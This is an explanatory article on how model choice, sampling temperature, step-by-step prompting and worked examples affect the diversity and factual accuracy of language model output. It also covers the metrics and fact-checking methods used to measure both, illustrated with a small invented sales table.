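# Diversity and factual accuracy in language model output: choosing the model, temperature, prompt and examples

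## What the settings do and what is being traded

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time, and a random draw usually decides each piece, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Many uses of these models, such as producing exam questions, synthetic training data, simulated survey responses and lists of ideas, need outputs that differ from one another, and often the outputs must also be true. Diversity here means how much the outputs in a set differ in meaning. Factual accuracy is the share of the outputs, or of the claims in them, that are true by a stated standard.

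Four choices affect both diversity and factual accuracy: the model, the sampling temperature (a number that controls how random the model's word choices are), whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and whether it contains worked examples. A configuration is one choice for each of the four.

A small invented table of units sold will serve as the running example.

| | Store 1 | Store 2 | Store 3 |
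|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Company B | 60 | 50 | 80 |

The task is to write thirty different true statements about these six figures. It adapts a chart-reading task that Wang, Hoffswell and colleagues (2024) gave to several models in *How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?* "Company B sells more than Company A in Store 3" is a good statement. "Company A sells less than Company B in Store 3" is also true but adds nothing to the list, and "Company A sells most in Store 3" is new but false. Six different figures make fifteen pairs, so there are only fifteen statements of the form "this figure is larger than that one". The rest of the list has to come from totals (165 for Company A, 190 for Company B), rankings, gaps, or other patterns, such as Company A selling most in the store where Company B sells least. Each of these takes a small calculation, which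 the model can get wrong.

### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. From all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Each added token therefore changes the distributions that come after it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*).

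Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If p_i is the original probability of token i and T is the temperature, the new probability is

`p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)`

That is, p_i(T) is proportional to p_i^(1/T), and the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model is about to start a new statement about the sales table, and only four tokens are possible.

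| First token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.913 | 0.70 | 0.490 |
| Store | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.262 |
| Both | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.166 |
| Neither | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.083 |

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability (0.49, 0.04, 0.0064 and 0.0004) and divides by their sum, 0.5368. At T = 2 it takes square roots instead. "Company" is 35 times as likely as "Neither" at T = 1, over a thousand times as likely at T = 0.5, and about six times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software decodes greedily instead.

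Temperature changes how likely sampling is to pick a token ranked below the model's top choice, but it never changes the ranking itself. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it, temperature "does not change what the model knows".

Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given point. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but the combined risk of drawing one can be serious. Holtzman and colleagues blamed this "unreliable tail" for the gibberish that the 2019 model GPT-2 produced under plain sampling. A truncation sampler discards improbable tokens before the draw. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token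 whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With the probabilities at T = 1 above, top-p at 0.9 keeps "Company" and "Store", while min-p at 0.1 has a threshold of 0.07 and also keeps "Both".

### Three ways to write the prompt

A direct prompt states the task and asks for the output at once. Studies usually call it the baseline. For the running job it could read:

> Company A sells 40 units in Store 1, 70 in Store 2 and 55 in Store 3. Company B sells 60, 50 and 80. Write thirty statements about these figures. Every statement must be true, and no two may mean the same thing.

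Step-by-step prompting, also known as chain-of-thought prompting, makes the model reason in text before it answers. After the same figures, the prompt continues:

> Let's take this step by step. Work out the total for each company and for each store, and put the six figures in order. Describe the patterns you see. Then write thirty statements. Every statement must be true, and no two may mean the same thing.

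The reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its later probabilities. Once "Company B: 190" is in the text, the model can copy that number into a statement about totals, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues split their version over three requests, asking first for the chart type and the variables, then for the pattern in the heights of the bars, and finally for thirty takeaways. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, so these models do something similar even with a direct prompt.

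A one-shot prompt contains one in-context example, a worked sample of the task:

> Company C sells 20, 35 and 30 units in Stores 1, 2 and 3. Company D sells 25, 15 and 40. Statements: Company C sells 85 units in all. Store 2 sells 50 units across both companies. Company D sells most in Store 3. Now write thirty such statements for Company A, which sells 40, 70 and 55, and Company B, which sells 60, 50 and 80.

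A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, and one with several is few-shot. Even a single example can be long. The one that Wang and colleagues supplied was a second chart with about 150 takeaways written by people. An example can also include reasoning. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, put one solved problem into every prompt they tested, and in the step-by-step version the solution included a chain of reasoning.

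### When variety is wanted

More variety is not always better. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories by what a user would count as a meaningful difference between two answers, and by how far anyone can check the answers. For choosing settings, the eight categories reduce to three kinds, shown in the last column.

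| Category | Example | What should differ | Checkable? | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | Yes | One right answer |
| Problem with one solution | Number of divisors of 196 | The method | Yes | One right answer |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | Yes | Many right answers |
| Random generation | Roll an imaginary die | The option | Yes | Many right answers |
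| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective | Partly | Many right answers |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy | Partly | Between many right answers and invention |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements | No | Invention |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint | No | Invention |

When a question has only one right answer, responses should vary only in wording or method, because if the answers differ, some are wrong. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and found that higher temperatures, and prompts that asked for different responses, produced two different answers on average to questions that had only one. Accuracy hardly applies to invention, such as writing a riddle. Diversity and accuracy both matter when many answers are right, which is the main case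 from here on. The sales job is an example, where anyone can check a statement against the table but nobody has a complete list of the true ones.

### Where the variety should appear

Someone who wants thirty different statements may mean thirty in one list, thirty from separate calls to the model, or one each for thirty users. The settings affect each case differently.

When a model writes a list in a single call, its context includes the statements it has already written, so it can avoid repeating them. Even greedy decoding can therefore produce a list of thirty different statements. Separate calls with the same prompt don't include each other's output, so only random sampling makes their results differ. With greedy decoding, they should all return the same text.

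Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems, which have a fixed answer but can be solved in different ways. When they asked Qwen3-8B for several solutions in one pass, 64% of the arithmetic steps in a set were distinct, against 35% for independent calls, and mean accuracy was almost the same (0.90 and 0.91). The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the single pass returned fewer solutions and so had fewer chances to repeat steps. With a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy fell from 0.89 with independent calls to 0.73 with a single pass. On open-ended questions, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got their most varied sets by requesting all the answers in a single prompt.

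Each user may get a varied list that is much the same as everyone else's, which is hard for a single user to notice. Switching models may not help. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They scored similarity in meaning on a scale where unrelated responses get 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity within one model was above 0.8 for 79% of the response sets. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

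Those figures overstate the sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that two responses to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. But when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river, and the rest were a long tail of rarer comparisons. If thirty users each ask for one metaphor, most will get the river, although the models can produce others.

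Getting the same answer from repeated calls is not evidence that the answer is true. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how often AI search services repeat their answers, warns that a stable answer can be wrong and an unstable one can list several valid options.

### Why variety and truth can pull apart

The four probabilities from the worked example could also occur later in a sentence, after the model has written "Company A sells most in Store". The candidates are then "2" at 0.70, "3" at 0.20, "1" at 0.08 and "4" at 0.02, and only "2" is true. The chance of a false statement is 30% at T = 1, about 9% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. Raising the temperature was harmless at the start of a sentence, because "Company", "Store", "Both" and "Neither" can all open a true statement, but the same temperature applies at both positions.

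In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a real model had to complete the statement that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. The token "light" had a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 and 34.4% at T = 3. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the accuracy lost at high temperature in mathematics problems to wrong tokens drawn at sensitive positions like this one.

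A better cutoff would not solve the problem because, according to *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), valid tokens do not always rank above invalid ones. The paper defines validity as the probability that an output is acceptable for the task, and diversity as how evenly the model spreads its valid outputs across all possible valid outputs. In the distributions the paper examines, a few valid tokens held most of the probability, and the rest were scattered among invalid tokens far down the ranking. A rule that keeps only top-ranked tokens therefore has to exclude some valid tokens or admit some invalid ones, and the losses build up over a long text. Theorists describe a similar tension between consistency (producing nothing invalid) and breadth (covering everything valid). One well-known algorithm discussed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024)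 starts out broad but inconsistent, and loses breadth as it becomes consistent.

Accepting more errors does not reliably make output more varied. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, a higher permitted error rate allows no extra breadth at all. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) reports a similar result from a test of common-sense questions. At a temperature of 0.5 the text was already about as varied as it would get, and raising the temperature further reduced accuracy while adding almost no variety.

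Variety can also increase with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models logic puzzles with two to six correct solutions each. The models kept returning the same solution, but they could usually find the others when given a clue that pointed to them. Which solution they returned depended heavily on the order in which the prompt listed the options. Randomising the order of presentation or of search on each call increased the spread of valid answers by 11 to 49 percentage points, and validity stayed within the researchers' allowed margin in 21 of 22 comparisons. Shuffling the text did not help with scheduling meetings, where the models' usual answer was the earliest free time. Hou and Tang did not test open-ended writing.

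Part of the apparent conflict comes from how diversity and quality are measured. When Jain and colleagues measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a general-purpose scoring model, GPT-4o seemed to lose much quality when its output was more varied. With measures fitted to each task, the loss was negligible for GPT-4o and small for the other models, though more noticeable for open-weight models.

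## Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

Comparing two configurations takes a number for how varied each one's output is. Several measures are in common use, and they can rank the same two sets of outputs in opposite orders. Suppose a model returns these six statements about the sales table:

1. Company B outsells Company A in Store 3.
2. At the third location, A trails its rival.
3. Store 3 sold more for B than A.
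4. Company A sells 165 units in all.
5. A's three stores add up to 165.
6. Company A sells most in Store 2.

All six statements are true, but they express only three different facts. Statements 1 to 3 express one fact, statements 4 and 5 express another, and statement 6 expresses the third.

### Counting different words

The cheapest measures look only at wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of n-grams that differ from one another:

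`distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams`

Studies usually average over several values of n. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) averages over single words, pairs and triples.

Statements 1 to 3 contain 24 words, 18 of them different, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.75. The template-based statements "Company A sells 40 units in Store 1", "Company A sells 70 units in Store 2" and "Company A sells 55 units in Store 3" also contain 24 words, but only 12 different ones.

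| Set | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Different facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements 1 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Template statements | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3 |

The higher score goes to the set that repeats one fact three times.

Text length also distorts the measure. Adding the three matching statements for Company B brings the template set to six facts and 48 words, 16 of them different. Distinct-1 drops from 0.50 to 0.33 although the number of facts has doubled, because words such as "sells" and "in" recur more often in a longer text. Guo and colleagues dealt with this by drawing 40,000 n-grams of each length at random from each model's output, so that every ratio had the same denominator. Distinct-n is still a quick way to spot repetitive phrasing, such as thirty exam questions that all begin with the same words.

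### Measuring distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The most common diversity measure of this type is the mean distance over all pairs of outputs:

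`D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))`

where n is the number of outputs and e_i is the embedding of output i.

Embeddings depend heavily on topic, and thirty statements about one table share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues put the typical similarity between different ideas for one prompt at about 0.7, and found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The Artificial Hivemind study had treated that level as a sign of convergence. "Company A sells most in Store 2" and "Company A sells most in Store 3" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are probably very close, even though one statement is true and the other is false.

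Friedman and Dieng (2022) pointed out in *The Vendi Score* that mean distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large set splits evenly into k unrelated groups, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k, so going from ten groups to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. Replacing a duplicate with something new can even lower the mean distance. For example, the six distances between four points on a line at 0, 0, 10 and 10 add up to 40. Moving one of the points from 0 to 1 gives three different positions instead of two, but reduces the total to 39. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) reports a similar case.

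Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied one property at a time (the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how unrelated the topics were) and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three tests, and the researchers advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, had the highest average rank correlation, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting more topics with one model and reasonable with another. These sets were far larger than a list of thirty statements and covered many topics.

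The Vendi score did fairly well in the same benchmark, with an average of 0.77. Friedman and Dieng start from a square table K that holds the similarity of every output to every other, with 1 for each output compared with itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ_i, numbers that describe how its entries are structured, are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

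`Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)`

A set of n identical outputs scores 1 and a set of n wholly dissimilar outputs scores n, so the score can be read as the number of different items. The user chooses the similarity function. If it gives 1 to two statements of the same fact and 0 to statements of different facts, the nonzero eigenvalues for the six statements are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the shares of the three facts, and the score is 2.75. If the similarity between different facts is instead 0.7, a typical level for embeddings, the same statements score only 1.80, and their mean pairwise distance falls from 0.73 to 0.22. Scores computed from embeddings can therefore help to compare two sets of outputs for the same prompt, but they are a poor measure of how many different things either set contains.

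The Vendi score can also wrongly fall when items become less similar. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) gives an example, and *Geometric Kernel Diversity* gives one with only three points, in which two move apart and the other distances stay fixed.

### Grouping outputs by meaning

For the sales job, a more direct method is to put outputs that mean the same thing into one group and count the groups. This is the distinct count, and for the six statements it is 3. It ignores how large the groups are. The effective number takes their sizes into account:

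`effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)`

where p_i is the share of outputs in group i. The groups hold 3, 2 and 1 statements, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.347, 0.366 and 0.299, which add up to 1.01, and the exponential of that is about 2.75. The set is about as varied as one with 2.75 equally common facts. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and it is also what the Vendi score reduces to when similarity is all or nothing.

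Thirty outputs have a distinct count of 3 whether they fall into groups of 28, 1 and 1 or into three groups of ten, but the effective number is 1.3 in the first case and 3 in the second. The distinct count suits someone who will delete the duplicates and keep one statement from each group. The effective number is more informative if thirty users each receive one output, because with groups of 28, 1 and 1 nearly everyone gets the same thing.

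An effective number should be reported with the share of the largest group. Among the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 617 made a single comparison. The effective number of comparisons among these was 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common comparisons would give, but the river alone accounted for 85.1%. When the count included responses that offered several metaphors to choose from, the effective number rose to 6.23.

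Grouping outputs requires a rule for what counts as different. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of prompts that invite many answers. They treat two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs. To form groups, their program compares each new output with one random member of each existing group. The output joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

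Errors build up in this procedure. When ten groups already exist, the classifier has to judge a new statement different from all ten to recognise it as new. If it were right 79% of the time on each comparison, independently, it would do so in only 9% of cases. The real figure should be higher, because errors are not independent and many comparisons are easier than those in the test. Still, a classifier good enough for ten outputs may merge too many groups in a list of thirty.

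A general-purpose language model can be better at judging whether two responses differ when the prompt specifies what kind of difference matters. Jain and colleagues gave three models a criterion for each type of task and compared their judgments with the majority vote of 11 people on 105 pairs of responses. The models' correlations with the majority vote were 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming one Spanish-speaking country, the classifier's correlation was only 0.13, while all three models matched the majority on every pair. However, there were only 15 such pairs, and they were easy to judge.

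The criterion for the sales table must cover borderline cases. For example, "Company B sells 25 more units than Company A in Store 3" implies statement 1 but adds the size of the gap. A reasonable instruction is "Count two statements as the same only if each one follows from the other without looking at the table," which would count these two as different.

### Similar content, different habits

The choice of measure also affects how alike different models appear. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study from November 2026, compared responses from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts on 25 measures, ranging from embeddings to the use of headings. To put these on one scale, they computed

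`N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)`

D_intra is the mean distance between two responses from the same model to the same prompt. D_inter is the distance between responses from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between responses drawn at random from all prompts and models. N compares these distances. It is 1 when responses from different models are no further apart than responses from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random responses.

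The three embedding distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so N was 0.91. N was 0.34 with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. It was 0.12 for the phrases that open a response and 0.10 for those that close it. The models largely agreed in content, but each had its own wording, layout and stock phrases. An n-gram measure can therefore show a gain in variety after a switch of model when only the stock phrases have changed.

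The figure of 0.91 probably makes the content look more alike than it is, because most random pairs answer different prompts and embeddings mainly reflect topic. Among responses to the same prompt, those from different models were 74% further apart than those from the same model. When Qiu and colleagues matched the responses sentence by sentence, using the same embedding model, N fell to 0.81. Sentence matching also correlated better with human ratings of similarity in meaning. On 90 pairs of responses, the correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.42 for embeddings of whole responses. Whole-response embeddings had no significant correlation with ratings of similarity in form.

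The two methods also gave opposite trends for models from five open-weight families released between 2024 and 2026. The embedding distance between models shrank by 10%, while the sentence-level distance grew by 9.6%. The trend within single models was more consistent, with responses to the same prompt becoming more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the cause is unclear.

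### How the number of outputs changes the score

A distinct count grows with the number of outputs. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and each of twenty others 1% of the time, ten independent outputs contain 2.9 different answers on average, and a hundred contain 13.7. Dividing by the number of outputs gives 0.29 and 0.14, which makes the larger sample look less varied. The effective number of the model's true distribution is 3.0, but small samples tend to underestimate it. For example, ten outputs split into groups of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.9.

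The simplest remedy is to compare configurations on equal numbers of outputs. Where that is impossible, the share of pairs that differ in meaning is a safer measure, because its expected value is the same for any number of independent outputs. The expected share is 0.36 for the imagined model. For the six statements, 11 of the 15 pairs differ, or 0.73. Statements written in a single list are not independent, so lists should be of equal length even when compared on this measure.

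### Counting only the correct outputs

Mistakes raise the scores on all of these measures. If statement 6 read "Company A sells most in Store 3", it would be false, but the distinct count would still be 3 and the effective number 2.75, compared with 2 and 1.96 for the five true statements alone. Garbled text scores even higher, because random words rarely repeat a phrase or a meaning.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured diversity among valid outputs only. They took 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and generated 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on all the inputs, however different the code looked. The score was

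`effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs generated`

Leaving validity out could reverse the ranking of models. In one comparison, a base model, which has had no post-training, looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs worked. When validity was counted, post-trained models scored higher than base models. The valid programs from preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning, but the preference-trained models produced so many more valid programs that they still scored higher.

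Dividing by the number of valid programs instead would favour a model with few of them, because a small set has fewer chances to contain repeats. Shypula and colleagues therefore also used a score based on pairs. For programs, their formula counts a valid and an invalid output as different and two invalid outputs as the same, so all the failures act as one extra group. Five identical valid outputs and five invalid ones would score 0.56, the same as ten valid outputs split evenly between two meanings. Their formula for stories avoids this by multiplying the distance between two outputs by the quality of both.

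Comparing behaviour instead of text would also work for the sales table. A script could translate each statement into a formula, such as "B3 > A3" for statements 1 to 3, and group the statements whose formulas are equivalent. Evaluating the formula also shows whether the statement is true. In the experiment, a program was valid if it ran without errors, but a statement about sales has to be true, so the distinct correct count is the number of groups whose statements are true.

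NoveltyBench combines variety and quality in another way. It imagines a user who reads the outputs in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p:

`utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ_{i=1}^{k} p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i`

Here k is the number of outputs, u_i is the quality of output i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the output starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8. If all six statements have a quality of 10, the list scores 5.0. Moving the three different facts to the front raises the score to 6.6, because the imaginary user may stop before the end.

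Of the 20 models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, the small Llama-3.2-1B had the highest distinct count, 6.74 out of 10. Its utility was only 2.81, while GPT-4o had a utility of 3.27 and a distinct count of 2.88. The quality scores came from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer, not which are true, so for the sales job it would make sense to set u_i to 10 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

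### Checking a measure against people

One way to test an automatic measure is to apply it to sets whose variety is already known. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowd workers write five responses with different content, then pick one and reword it five times. A measure of content variety should score the first set higher than the second. Across three writing tasks, the rank correlation between scores and the known variety was 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct-n and 0.59 to 0.77 for a sentence-embedding model. For human raters who saw only the finished sets, it was 0.63 to 0.85.

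The ranking was different for sets made more or less varied by changing the temperature. Distinct-n then scored 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human raters, probably because a higher temperature mostly changed the wording in models of that time. A measure's rise with temperature therefore doesn't show that it detects new content.

Human ratings of diversity also need care. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, raters marked varied sets down when the writing was poor. The researchers therefore had them rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses, so a single overall rating of thirty statements isn't practical. Judging pairs is easier, but thirty statements make 435 pairs, so raters would have to judge a random sample.

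For the sales job, two people could label about a hundred pairs of outputs as same or different, drawing from every configuration under comparison, and then compare their labels with the automatic grouping. Wang and colleagues likewise compared machine-made groups with manual ones in their chart study. Counting wrongly merged and wrongly split pairs separately helps, since wrong merges lower the distinct count and wrong splits raise it. Error rates should also be similar across configurations. If the judge splits paraphrases more often when the wording is unusual, it will overstate the variety of configurations that produce more unusual wording.

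Perfect agreement is unrealistic. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people gave matching labels 90% of the time overall, but only 74% of the time for creative writing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that a language model's ratings of diversity matched those of expert annotators in 80.6% of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues are more sceptical of using models as judges, because models tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own and their ratings change with the wording of the prompt. They conclude that nobody has yet validated a measure of variety in meaning for open-ended prompts at the scale of current studies. Statements about a table are much easier to judge, because two people with the figures can usually agree on whether a pair reports the same fact.

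## Measuring how many of the outputs are true

Different outputs are useful here only if they are also true, and checking that requires a standard. The standard for the sales job is the table, and for a biography it is world knowledge, which in practice means whatever evidence a checker can find. Mathematics problems and trivia questions usually come with a reference answer, and programs come with tests.

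The same outputs can get different scores depending on the standard used to check them. "Both companies sell computers" may be true, but nothing in the table supports it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored model-written biographies against web search results, then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. It gave a true claim without evidence the same mark as a false one. With Wikipedia as the standard, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed.

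### Coding statements by hand

People can directly check statements about six figures. In a chart study, Wang and colleagues sorted statements into accurate, ambiguous and inaccurate. One of their ambiguous examples was "the strategy a company uses affects its revenue", which no one can confirm or refute from a chart of revenues.

A statement can also be ambiguous because it is true under some readings and false under others. "Company A's sales are steadier than Company B's" is false if we measure steadiness by the gap between the best and worst stores, which is 30 units for both companies. It is true if we use the standard deviation (12.2 units for A, 12.5 for B), but false if we divide the standard deviation by average sales (22% for A, 20% for B).

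Without a middle category, coders have to call vague statements true or false, and they may choose differently. The middle category also separates vague lists from wrong ones. Two configurations in the chart study averaged 20.5 and 20 accurate statements out of 30, but the first averaged only 1.5 inaccurate statements and the second averaged 8. The first is better for someone who plans to use the list without checking it.

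Ambiguity affects published benchmarks too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. The ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect information in the source in 38% of the ambiguous cases, vague wording in 30%, missing background knowledge in 20% and rounding in 10%. After they removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the labels, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth.

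Two coders can reduce these problems by agreeing on rules before they start. In the chart study, both coders labelled the same 30 statements separately, then discussed them until they agreed on guidelines. Each coder then took one chart, and the researchers averaged the two scores for each configuration. A strict coder would therefore have lowered every configuration's score. But after the practice round only one coder labelled each statement, so the study can't show how well the guidelines worked.

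A better procedure is to have both coders label a second batch independently and to report how often they agree. The percentage alone can mislead when most statements are true. If each coder calls 90% of statements accurate and the rest inaccurate, purely random labels would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two coders agree on 90% of statements and p_e is 0.82, kappa is only 0.44. The coders should calculate both p_o and kappa before they discuss their disagreements.

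Human labels can be poor even when the coders are experts. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Among these claims, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be true or false, most of them with planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers. Some of that gain came from the better checkers and from seeing the claims again. Checking a sales table is much easier, but hiding a few known false statements among the rest is a simple way to test whether coders are paying attention.

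### Checking longer text claim by claim

A paragraph can be partly true, so a single label for all of it loses information. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that scores each piece of information separately. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Find evidence for each one in a chosen source.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
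4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total.

For a text y with a set of atomic facts A_y and a source C, the score is

`f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ_{a in A_y} [a is supported by C]`

where the bracket is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's score is the average over the prompts it responds to.

The sentence "Company B sells 190 units in all, 25 more than Company A, and leads in every store" makes three claims. The total and the gap are right, but Company A leads in Store 2, so the sentence scores 2/3. If every statement in a list must be true, the whole sentence should count as false. Huang and colleagues use this stricter rule and count a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported.

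*OpenFActScore* (2025) states that the method assumes there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, every fact has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. The score also ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can score higher by writing less.

The score can also rise when a model pads its text. Thirty copies of one true statement about the sales table would score 100%. VeriScore, a 2024 successor that extracts only claims a checker could verify, still counts true claims that are repeated or off topic. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting off-topic claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for other factual prompts.

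Splitting the text into claims also causes errors. A claim can lose the context that made it true, or the model can change its meaning when rewriting it. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to avoid splitting sentences unnecessarily. The program maps which people, things and dates each sentence connects, then checks simple sentences whole and complicated ones connection by connection. If the evidence doesn't settle a connection, the program rewrites that part as a fuller claim and searches again. In one test without the step that sorts sentences by complexity, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of search results instead of searching again lowered that share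 to 11%.

DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, does more research on each claim. It uses the whole report as context, searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries omit. It repeats the process if there is still not enough evidence.

These checkers agree with human labels to very different degrees. SAFE, in the table below, is a 2024 checker that uses search results to judge claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, so random guessing scores 50%.

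| Checker | Material | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 300 claims from model responses | 84% agreement |
| VeriScore | Research reports | 52.5% accuracy |
| SAFE | Research reports | 55.9% accuracy |
| ElementCheck with Qwen3-235B | General and scientific text | 70.4% balanced accuracy |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | Research reports | 87.2% accuracy |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and in how they measure success. Still, the two VeriScore results show that a good result on one kind of text does not guarantee a good result on another. The 84% figure measures agreement with the consensus of two annotators, who agreed with each other on 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50).

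The figure for DeepFact-Eval may be somewhat too high, since the experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reading its verdicts. On two older benchmarks, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the existing labels. It is also expensive. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim and was 83.4% accurate. Checking related claims in groups of five reduced the cost to $0.30 per claim and the accuracy to 77.9%.

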